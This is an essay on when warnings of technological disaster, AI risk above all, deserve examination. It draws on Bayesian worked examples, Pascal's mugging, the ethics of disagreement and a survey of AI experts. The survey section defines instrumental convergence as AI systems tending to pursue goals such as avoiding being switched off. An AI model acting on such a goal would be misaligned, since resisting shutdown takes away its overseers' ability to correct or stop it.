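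The 10 per cent rate has to apply to false arguments that have already convinced the reader, and these may be unusually hard to refute. Reviewers who trained in the same field as the reader and make the same assumptions may also miss the same mistakes. If 30 per cent of the false arguments got past them instead of 10, 891 false warnings would remain beside the 72 true ones, and the probability would be about 7 per cent. Reviewers who only repeated the reader's judgement would leave it at 3 per cent. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues' paper doesn't count as 22 separate checks just because it has 22 authors.

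Independent checks can together provide strong evidence even if each is weak. Earman shows that enough independent witnesses can establish almost anything, provided that each is at least somewhat more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Ten independent reviewers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 1,024.

Another check is whether the same argument would have predicted disasters that never occurred. Philosophers say such an argument "proves too much". For example, someone might argue that a technology is powerful and will become cheap, that some people are malicious, and that one of them will therefore use it to destroy civilisation. This argument would have applied equally well to dynamite. Ord and colleagues suggest a numerical version of this check for risk models. If a model also predicts how often smaller disasters should happen,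 those predictions can be compared with the historical record.

In the example above, suppose that arguments for true warnings pass this test 70 per cent of the time and arguments for false warnings pass it 35 per cent of the time. Passing would raise the probability from 20 to about 33 per cent, while failing would lower it to about 10 per cent. Reassuring arguments can fail the test too. Anyone who relied on the argument that "people have used it for decades and nothing terrible has happened" would have judged leaded petrol safe.

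Chan and colleagues' comparison with computer chips can serve as such a test. If their argument were only that a technology which improves its own tools will improve explosively, chips would be a serious counterexample, since they have never brought years of progress in a few months. The reply that AI could do far more of the work on its successors is fair if the amount of human work explains why chips didn't improve explosively. Somebody could investigate that without waiting to see what AI does.

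## When an argument may be set aside unread and when it must be examined

Nobody has time to investigate every warning. People who decide not to investigate one often say only "I don't buy it", which could mean that they disbelieve the warning, won't act on it or won't study it. These responses are separate. A householder who doesn't believe her house will burn down this year may still buy insurance. A doctor who thinks a lump is probably harmless may rule out surgery for now but still order a scan.

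Disbelieving a warning, doing nothing about it and leaving its argument unexamined each need a separate justification. Improbability alone can justify disbelief. Doing nothing is reasonable only if a precaution would be a greater burden than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Leaving the argument unexamined requires a reason to think that examining it would waste effort, perhaps because the result couldn't change what anyone did, or because somebody more competent has already looked. The record of past alarms can support disbelief directly, but it can't justify the other two without some information about the burden of taking precautions or examining the argument.

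### Reasons for leaving an argument unread

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Inventors kept sending them, and some had ruined their families in the attempt to build one. Few people today would criticise the academy's decision. A physicist who receives forty pages of drawings for such a machine knows it won't work, even if she can't find the mistake, because no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. Reading the drawings would take hours and almost certainly wouldn't change her conclusion.

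Physics rules out every perpetual motion machine, so a design for one can be rejected unread. The record of technology fears doesn't justify rejecting a new warning unread, because the warning could be true even after a long list of false alarms. Mazur judged more than half of the health warnings he checked to be valid.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that people can often keep even a controversial belief without finding the flaw in an argument against it. He starts with easy cases. Someone who can't spot the mistake in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that it doesn't. A murderer may have no idea how another person's fingerprints got on the weapon, but he still knows that he is guilty. Fantl thinks the same can be true in ethics, politics and religion, because there could easily be an argument that looks flawless against any controversial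 thing a person knows. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, held that people who can't refute the other side's reasons have no ground for preferring their own opinion.

On Fantl's account, amateurs are oddly better placed than trained people to dismiss an argument whose flaw they can't find. People who know no statistics should expect statistical arguments to fool them, so their failure to find a flaw in one is only weak evidence that it is sound. If a good teacher has trained them to judge such arguments and they still can't find the flaw, it becomes harder for them to dismiss the argument and still know that it is wrong.

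Fantl's defence is meant for people who know that the argument's conclusion is false. A sceptic who gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance doesn't know that it won't happen, just as someone holding one of a hundred lottery tickets doesn't know before the draw that it will lose. The defence might cover Andreessen if he knows that AI systems can't have goals, but he would have to know this from facts about AI, not from the history of moral panics.

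Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, gives a reason for not judging an argument oneself, and it applies even to people who have no idea whether the argument's conclusion is true. He compares three ways an ordinary person can approach a public controversy: adopt the view of most experts, study the arguments and judge for oneself, or suspend judgement. Someone who could use only one of two measuring instruments, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, would choose the first, even if the second was their own eyes. Huemer argues that when experts agree, a layperson who studies the question will reach either the same view, which gains nothing, or a different one, which is probably wrong. When experts disagree despite their advantages, the layperson is unlikely to do better and should suspend judgement.

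Huemer argues that combining the experts' opinions with one's own would make little difference, because a layperson's impression should count for less than a typical expert's. He adds that people are tempted to give their own impressions too much weight. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, whereas part of its value is in forming a person's identity as a critical thinker. This is a good reason to think some questions through, though it hardly justifies studying every warning.

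Huemer's advice gives only limited support to dismissing warnings. If experts disagree about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe, he recommends suspending judgement, not concluding that the technology is safe. He also makes an exception for cases where many experts have not seriously tried to assess the arguments, or where something such as bias makes them worse at it than ordinary people. The 80 per cent reliability figure doesn't apply to experts who haven't examined the arguments.

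### The dogmatism paradox

It is easy to slide from Fantl's position into a much less reasonable one. In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke described an argument that seems to let anyone who knows something ignore all future evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published a version the following year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car:

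1. I know that my car is in the car park.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So if my reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a truck tow away a car just like mine, I should disregard his report.

The same reasoning would justify dismissing a phone call from the towing company and even the sight of the empty parking space. Harman's answer, which most philosophers accepted, is that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, I know that any report that my car isn't there would be misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know that my car is there, in which case I no longer know that he is wrong.

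This explains why I should take into account what Doug says once he has told me, but not why I shouldn't avoid him beforehand. Salow's *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (2024) compares avoiding him to taking a pill that would stop me from ever changing my mind. Someone deciding whether to open a book that argues against their beliefs is in the same position, because they don't yet have the evidence.

One way to close this gap uses probabilities. If almost everything we know has some chance of being false, evidence may be worth examining for the unlikely case in which we are wrong. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, under some assumptions that philosophers still debate, that a person can expect to do at least as well by gathering free evidence as by ignoring it. Salow thinks we can close the gap without probabilities. If the book does contain strong evidence against my belief, I may no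 longer be entitled to that belief, so I can't assume that leaving the book unread would protect me from losing a true one.

Harman's answer also doesn't cover weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still knows it after a short run of heads, so they could use Kripke's argument to disregard the run. If they did this every time, they would never notice if a coin was biased. A sceptic can make the same mistake with a series of warning signs, none of which is alarming alone. If the signs are independent, they can add up to strong evidence, but a sceptic who disregards each one will miss it.

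"I already know it's wrong" is therefore a poor reason to refuse evidence that takes no time, effort or money to consider. Good's proof doesn't apply when considering the evidence takes substantial resources, such as a month to examine an argument. The sceptic then has to show that the examination isn't worth a month.

### A parallel dispute about conspiracy theories

Philosophers have debated a very similar question about conspiracy theories. Generalists think people can judge such theories as a class, without considering particular ones, while particularists think each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Taylor and Buenting introduced the distinction in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data* (2010) and took the particularist side, using Watergate as an example.

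Watergate also shows that one of the three acts can be justified when another is not. In June 1972 police caught five burglars in the offices of the Democratic National Committee in Washington, and President Nixon's spokesman called it a third-rate burglary attempt. Someone told that week that the White House was hiding its part in a campaign of political spying could reasonably have doubted it, and it would have been much too early to remove the president. But one of the burglars was the security coordinator of Nixon's re-election committee, so reporters would have been wrong to ignore the story.

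Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalists tell us what to think before we have thought about it. He was answering Patrick Stokes, who takes a middle position in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*. Stokes agrees that strict generalism fails, but thinks the history of conspiracy theorising as a social practice can give us good, though not conclusive, reasons to reject some of the claims it produces. He also considers the moral harm of accusing people of conspiracy. *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* notes that the view particularists oppose is often a weak one, which holds that there is, by default or at first sight, something wrong with believing such theories. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, would prefer philosophers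 to drop both labels.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a conspiracy theory. *Some problems with particularism* (2022) favours defining conspiracy theories as theories that conflict with what recognised authorities claim, and argues that particularists' definition is far too broad. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) defines them as theories undermined by the testimony of better-placed people. Generalism follows from that definition, because any theory that fits it already has evidence against it.

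Sceptics about technology fears can't use this argument, because a warning about a technology doesn't have to contradict the experts. Chan and colleagues, for example, include employees of the companies that build the systems they are worried about. Stokes' argument applies much better to warnings about technology, since it relies on the history of a type of claim. It gives us a reason to doubt these warnings, but good evidence in a particular case can outweigh that reason, just as evidence can outweigh a prior under Bayes' rule. The sceptic still has to decide whether to look for that evidence.

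### What an examination is worth

An invented example shows how to make that decision. A warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true. Ignoring it would cost £10 billion if the hazard is real, and a £500 million precaution would prevent the harm completely. The expected loss from ignoring the warning is 1 per cent of £10 billion, or £100 million, so ignoring it is better than paying for the precaution. At these costs, the precaution is worth taking only if the chance of a real hazard is above 5 per cent.

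Now suppose experts can examine the argument at a cost of 10, and that they flag 80 per cent of real hazards and 5 per cent of false ones. If 100 of 10,000 such warnings are real, the experts flag 80 of the real ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. A flagged warning therefore has an 80 in 575 chance of being real, or about 14 per cent. That is above 5 per cent, so people should take the precaution. An unflagged warning has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being real, so people can ignore it.

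| Policy | Examination | Precautions | Harm that still occurs | Expected loss per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Take the precaution at once | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Examine, then act only on a flag | 10 | 28.75 | 20 | 58.75 |

Examining each warning lowers the expected loss from 100 to about 59. So a person who thinks the danger is 99 per cent likely to be imaginary is right to disbelieve it and not to take the precaution yet, but would make a serious mistake by refusing to examine the warning. Even a hazard that the examination flags is probably not real, but it is worth guarding against.

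With these costs, examining the argument is the best policy for any prior between about 0.5 and 20 per cent. Below that range, a false alarm is so likely that the examination costs more than it saves, and above it, taking the precaution immediately is cheaper. Two people who put the chance that a warning is true at 1 per cent and 15 per cent should therefore both want it examined, even though without an examination the first would do nothing and the second would take the precaution.

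An examination is useful only if the examiner can tell true arguments from false ones well enough. Suppose the examiner, like Alexander with ancient history, finds false arguments almost as convincing as true ones. Finding an argument convincing then barely raises the estimated chance of the hazard, which stays far below the 5 per cent needed to justify the precaution. People would forgo the precaution whatever the result, so the 10 spent on the examination would be wasted. This is a good argument for Huemer's advice, but it supports choosing a better examiner rather than leaving the warning unexamined.

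Someone who receives hundreds of warnings can save effort by looking at each one quickly first. Suppose this first look takes 1 unit of effort and passes 90 per cent of real hazards and 30 per cent of false ones, and experts fully examine only the warnings that pass. The average effort per warning falls from 10 units to about 4. If mistakes at the two stages are independent, the expected loss also falls, to about 43, because fewer false warnings lead to unnecessary precautions. The Paris academy could safely skip even the first look, but a journalist or civil servant who deals with technology warnings usually can't.

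### Pascal's mugging

The larger the possible loss, the more an examination is worth. If the hazard in the example would cause a loss of 10 billion instead of 10,000, and the other costs stayed the same, examining it would be worthwhile at a prior as low as 1 in 230 million. This seems to let anyone demand attention for any claim by asserting a large enough loss.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells a story about this problem, which Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay the money many times over. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. When the mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal sensibly replies that such a large payment is much less likely. So the mugger claims to have magic powers that can create any number of happy days. Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that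 the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and his wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

Pascal was right the first time, when he thought a larger promise was less likely to be kept. The second time, he mistakenly agreed on a probability before he heard how much the mugger would promise.

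Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a version of the right answer in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more and assume that the first restaurant is closer to average than it looks. Karnofsky wants donors to apply the same caution to rough estimates of how much good a charity does.

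His model starts with a bell-shaped prior for the value of an action, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action has value X. If the error in the estimate is also bell-shaped, the best guess is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. The prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of 1/X², so the best guess is

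(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

A claimed value of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so the larger an ungrounded claim is, the lower the best guess of the true value. But if the estimate of 10 had an error of only 1, the best guess would be 5, so good evidence still makes a large difference. Karnofsky's own rule is that "the more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require."

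The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, as *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out in reply. Under Karnofsky's bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so extreme values are almost completely ruled out before anyone looks at the evidence. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on flawed safety arguments, made a similar objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post, agreeing that estimates need adjusting but thinking a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's. Karnofsky himself warns that too strong a prior amounts to ignoring new evidence.

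Asteroids are a useful test because a large impact is very unlikely but could be catastrophic. The reply to Karnofsky uses an estimate that an asteroid the size of the one involved in the extinction of the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If every such impact would kill everyone, the chance of extinction from one is about 1 in a million per century, or very roughly 10,000 expected deaths. Search programmes ruled out an imminent impact of that size for about $100 million, or roughly $10,000 for each expected life at stake. That seems a reasonable price for examining the risk, and the search was not a case of Pascal's mugging.

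The two cases differ in where the probabilities come from. Researchers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and counts of asteroids, and they would get the same figure if an impact killed only a thousand people. The mugger's figure rests only on Pascal's reluctance to call anything impossible. Some other stranger with magic powers is also about as likely to reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel. A claim therefore must be examined only if there is some evidence for its probability that is independent of the size of the disaster. A mechanism with parts that someone can check, such as Chan and colleagues' estimates of r, justifies at least a first look.

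It isn't always clear whether an argument may be set aside unread. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer without claiming any magical powers. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect it. Even if he is right about all of that, he still needs a reason to think that buying him a pint is more likely to help humanity than to harm it.

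People often call warnings about AI "Pascal's mugging", but many don't rely on tiny probabilities. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A critic may have good reasons to think this is a thousand times too high, but their disagreement is then about the probability of the disaster, and examining the argument could help settle it.

### Who should do the examining

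In the example, the examination was valuable because somebody could take the precaution if the result was bad. Most private readers can't. Someone convinced by Chan and colleagues' paper can't slow down AI research alone, and may also be a poor judge of the argument. Reading it may still be worthwhile, as Vaidya thinks, or may help them decide how to vote. But if a million readers each spent a weekend on it, they would repeat work that a few competent people could do much better.

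Experts can't all excuse themselves in this way. Huemer wrote his paper for professional philosophers rather than laypeople, because experts can't judge a new argument by asking what experts think until enough of them have examined it. They also can't use Fantl's excuse that an amateur should expect to be fooled. Not every expert has to take part, though. Fantl discusses three possible sources of a duty to answer an argument: the practice of arguing itself, the good consequences of open debate, and the right of the person making the argument to a hearing. He denies that these usually bind each individual, but says the third might create a duty for a group. A field could fulfil such a duty by making sure that some of its members examine each serious warning and publish what they find.

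Anyone who publicly declares an argument wrong takes on more responsibility than someone who ignores it. A columnist can honestly write "I haven't read this paper, but warnings like it are usually false." If the columnist instead writes that the paper is nonsense, readers will assume somebody has checked its argument.

Regulators have the best reason to commission an examination, since they can impose precautions and are supposed to weigh everyone's losses. But they also have to ask what the examination could have detected. The 1920s committee on leaded petrol studied adults over a few months, which couldn't show how decades of exposure would affect children's intelligence, so its report should have reassured people much less than it did.

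Developers usually know the most about their own technology and can examine it most cheaply. They also expose other people to the risk, which is a good reason to make them pay for the examination. But they have the most to lose from finding a hazard. Suppose a developer's examiners, without being dishonest, give the product the benefit of the doubt and recognise only 40 per cent of real hazards instead of 80. In the example, the expected loss then rises from about 59 to about 97, barely below the 100 expected from ignoring the warning. Independent examiners with the developer's information but no stake in the product could avoid most of that increase.

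## What other people's unexamined dismissals tell you

Most people who hear a warning will never study the argument for it or read a report by anyone who has. But they will hear other people's opinions of it, and if the warning is unusual, most of those people will reject it without having studied it either. An *unexamined dismissal* like this may reflect years of relevant experience, or it may only repeat what somebody else said, so a listener has to ask what the person dismissing the warning knew before deciding how much weight to give the dismissal.

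### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreements between people who are equally well placed to judge. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who have been right equally often in the past look at a restaurant bill and work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. The other friend's answer is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is, not about the subject itself.

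Adam Elga turned this idea into a general rule called the equal weight view. Before two people look into a question, each should ask who would more likely be right if they came to disagree. If they think both are equally likely to be right, each should give both opinions the same weight when they do disagree, however convincing their own reasoning seems. Otherwise, someone could decide that they were the better judge just by counting every disagreement as the other person's mistake.

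Thomas Kelly objects that this rule neglects the original evidence. He imagines two people who both misread evidence that supports only 30 per cent confidence in a claim. One is 70 per cent confident and the other is 90 per cent confident, so when they meet they settle on 80 per cent. Kelly thinks it would be absurd to call 80 per cent reasonable just because they split the difference correctly. On his *total evidence view*, what they should believe depends on both the original evidence and each other's opinions, so a person who has reasoned well may need to adjust their confidence less than one who has reasoned badly.

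In these examples, both people have seen the same evidence. Someone who hasn't read Chan and colleagues' paper is less able to judge whether its argument works than someone who has, just as someone who hasn't seen the bill is less able to work out how to divide it. Elga's question gives the same result. If a competent reader spends a week on the paper and then disagrees with a colleague who never opened it, the reader is more likely to be right about the paper.

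The colleague may still know something useful. Suppose a waiter who hasn't seen the friends' bill says lunch there never costs more than $30 a head. The friends should check their arithmetic and whether the bill is theirs. Similarly, an engineer who builds data centres may know how long it takes to add computing power, which affects whether Chan and colleagues' feedback loop would stall.

People can also have good reasons for doubt before anyone has put those reasons into words. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* gives an example from the debate about a "fast take-off", in which AI would improve very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The early arguments for this had significant gaps, and when others later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers became more sympathetic to that view. Someone who had doubted the early case but couldn't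 say why may have sensed a real weakness, or may just have been lucky.

Background knowledge is least reliable when a warning depends on something new. Few people knew more physics than Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy, or Enrico Fermi, who at first thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely.

Elga's rule has less effect on large disputes than on restaurant bills. He points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither would have considered the other an equal in the first place. People who disagree about AI risk likewise tend to disagree about whether machines can have goals and how far to trust trends. Each side can then easily discount the other, especially by calling it biased. Nathan Ballantyne, whose work The Philosopher reviews, warns that people may see bias in others because they overlook their own.

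### When an argument makes credentials irrelevant

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* claims that someone who has studied an argument needs to care much less what other people think of it. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

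Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. When it is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know that it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, the sprinkler is said to *screen off* the night.

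He thinks authority works in the same way. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments will tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but a person who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

This holds only if the person can judge the argument. Yudkowsky says a technical case is just impressive noises to anyone else. Alexander found every theory of ancient history convincing, and a reader like him gains almost nothing from having the argument and still has to rely on the expert.

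Even a competent reader can't ignore authority completely. Experts are more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument may take decades of experience to judge. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, even though he once found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books. He also relies on authority for global warming, because there are so many observations that checking them oneself is even more hopeless than choosing whom to trust. A commenter, Robin, added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them.

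The formula also assumes that experts formed their beliefs by looking at the argument. A critic who hasn't read it must have had some other reason, and we have to find out what that reason was, because reading the argument can't tell us whether it was good. Once the data-centre engineer has told us that a new site takes two years to build, and we have confirmed this, the engineer's disbelief adds little further evidence. If the critic's reason was that most warnings turn out to be false, anyone who started from the record of past warnings has already taken it into account.

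### Dismissals that repeat the record

Suppose an official puts the chance that a new warning is true at 1 per cent, because 1 in 100 similar warnings came true. The official then asks ten scientists, and all ten call the warning nonsense. If they said so only because such warnings are usually false, the official should stay at 1 per cent, since that estimate already takes the record of past warnings into account.

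This mistake is easy to make because the scientists will usually be right. Someone who dismisses every warning in this example will be right 99 per cent of the time, probably more often than a careful examiner who raises a few false alarms. But that person would have dismissed this warning whether it was true or false, so the dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the official no information about whether the warning is true.

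Most people are a little more discerning than that. Suppose 95 per cent of people would dismiss a false warning and 90 per cent would dismiss a true one. Each dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The table shows how different reactions should affect someone who starts out thinking the warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true.

| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the warning is true |
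|---|---|---|
| One person dismisses it | 0.95 | 0.95% |
| Fifty people dismiss it, each for independent reasons | 0.07 | 0.07% |
| One person dismisses it and 49 others copy that person | 0.95 | 0.95% |
| One person, chosen at random, doesn't dismiss it | 2 | 2% |

The fifty independent dismissals are strong evidence because, if the warning were true, we would expect about five of the fifty people to take it seriously. The 49 copied dismissals add no evidence because those people would have copied any opinion. The last row shows that when nearly everyone dismisses warnings, hearing that someone took one seriously is more informative than hearing that someone dismissed it. But this holds only if the person was chosen at random, because anyone who searches a large enough group can find a few people who take a false warning seriously.

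In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once we know what the guru thinks, we have no more reason to believe him if he has ten thousand followers than if he has ten. Followers' agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree with him had he been wrong. For example, a chemist who trusts a colleague's judgement of a safety report may add some evidence even without reading the report, because she might have noticed if the colleague was careless.

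It is hard to tell how many independent opinions a consensus is based on. A thousand scientists might reject a warning because three respected colleagues studied it and found a mistake. Their agreement is then roughly as strong as the evidence from those three examinations, which could be very strong. But they might also reject it because each assumes that somebody else has studied it. The only way to tell is to ask who studied it. The same caution applies to open letters of alarm with thousands of signatures, since many signers may have trusted the first few names.

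### Why those who know an argument best tend to believe it

People who believe a warning often complain that its critics haven't engaged with the arguments, and add that nearly everyone who has engaged with them agrees. Both claims could be true even if the warning is false. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length from a blog post in which the economist Philip Trammell explains why.

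When people come across an unusual claim, Trammell says, they hear a first round of arguments for it, and those who aren't convinced lose interest. The others raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. In his model, how convincing an argument seems to a person depends on its true strength plus a random error. Some people will therefore find even a weak argument convincing, and only they stay to hear the next one.

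Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round. After each round, half of the listeners continue if the claim is false, and 70 per cent continue if it is true.

| After round | Still listening if half continue | Still listening if 70% continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 700 |
| 2 | 250 | 490 |
| 3 | 125 | 343 |
| 4 | 63 | 240 |
| 5 | 31 | 168 |

In both columns, nearly everyone remaining after five rounds believes the claim, because the people who didn't believe it have dropped out. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by filtering people before observing them. Learning that the people who know the argument best are almost all believers therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

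The number of people who left is much better evidence. Of the 1,000, 168 stay convinced if the claim is true and 31 if it is false, so if a person picked at random before the first round is still convinced after the fifth, the likelihood ratio is about 5. But usually nobody records who lost interest. People may also have left because they were busy or bored, in which case a sound but tedious argument would lose as many listeners as a bad one. It would help to know how many people give up on equally long arguments about other subjects.

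A better test would present the whole case, including the replies to it, to people who did not select themselves. Jurors do something like this in a trial. Paying sceptics to stay to the end also helps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, did this in 2023 with a group who doubted that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

Trammell's filter also makes believers feel that every critic is wrong. In the right-hand column, 832 people leave, 300 of them in the first round, 210 in the second, 147 in the third, and so on. Each round convinces 70 per cent of those who hear it, so most people who know the reply to an objection will think the objection fails. Believers can then say that each sceptic relies on an objection that most informed people reject, even though five-sixths of those who began listening became sceptics. The sceptics may still be right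 about the conclusion, because small doubts about each step add up.

A commenter named Raemon said that reading critics had made him more worried about AI. At first he held back because he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. Over about four years he read replies to the argument, including some by Hanson, and decided the critics did not seem to understand or address its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for a claim, but thought the selection effect limited how much anyone could learn from them.

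The filter would produce many bad replies even to a false claim. A critic who left after the second round can't answer the arguments of the fourth, and will look ignorant to anyone who stayed. Raemon's experience would be stronger evidence if the critics he read had studied the whole argument and still found no good objection. He says he has since seen critics who engage with most of the real points, and that they changed his mind more about what to do than about whether the risk is large.

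In a Twitter thread that Noosphere89 quotes, 1a3orn suggested that a movement may face fewer objections to its later arguments if its early ones are bad. He compared this to email fraud, in which an obviously dubious opening drives away all but the most trusting readers, who are the only ones likely to send money. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, since critics stop reading and followers conclude that nobody can refute the movement's arguments. 1a3orn thinks this can happen without anyone intending it.

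A small group of believers may still be right. Noosphere89 notes that in some fields a few people are far better than the rest, so they may see something everyone else has missed. From outside, such a group looks much like one the filter has misled. One clue is what its members believed before they studied the question. *Ingroup deference*, which discusses the effective altruism movement, argues that if a community's beliefs were unusual from the start, it makes sense to move towards outsiders' views. If its members began with ordinary views and changed their minds as they learned more, their agreement is better evidence for their view.

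### A survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some idea of how many experts know the arguments about AI risk. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

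He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. It is central to many arguments that AI could be dangerous, yet only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For logistic regression, a standard statistical method, that last figure was only 2 per cent.

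People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger for the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

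Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the research, not from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but Trammell's filter could produce the same figures. Here are two invented histories of 1,000 researchers:

- **Ignorance.** At first, 40 per cent are worried about AI. A compulsory course then teaches 200 of them, chosen at random, about instrumental convergence, and the share of these who are worried rises to 60 per cent.
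- **Filter.** From the start, 440 researchers are worried and 560 are not. Of the worried, 120 look up instrumental convergence because the subject interests them, and so do 80 of the others. Reading about it changes nobody's mind.

Both histories end with 200 researchers who know the idea, 60 per cent of them worried, and 800 who don't, 40 per cent of them worried. A survey taken afterwards would give the same results for both. In the first history, teaching everyone about the idea would make many more researchers worried, but in the second it would make no difference.

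The safety researchers selected themselves, since someone who thinks AI is safe is unlikely to make a career of AI safety. They averaged 1.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were at most about ten safety researchers, but a group that size could largely account for a correlation as small as −0.23.

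Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

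The warnings changed fewer minds than we might expect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading. The readings also took less than five minutes, which is too short to present the whole case. And although Field chose the readings at random, the participants were self-selected, since nine in ten people ignored the survey.

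The survey shows that many AI experts who dismiss the risk barely know what instrumental convergence is, so they can't have rejected it after studying it. Their opinion may still be useful evidence about what machine learning can do. The experts weren't generally complacent either, since 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated.

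### How far to defer

Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* proposes a way to use other people's opinions without treating them as final. He recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. By trustworthy people he means those who meet standards that many others would accept, such as success in science or business, and not just those who impress you. The people we find impressive often share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

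Beckstead's condition about evidence matters when people dismiss an argument they haven't heard. Their dismissal is a starting point, and the next step is to work out how they would respond to the argument. It is easy to imagine that sensible people would agree with you, so he recommends trying to persuade some to find out.

Beckstead means honest persuasion, not winning debates. If the world's smartest creationist debated an ordinary high school student who accepts evolution, the student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, because they know that other people could defend evolution better. Beckstead thinks someone who keeps winning arguments for an unusual view should consider whether they are like the creationist.

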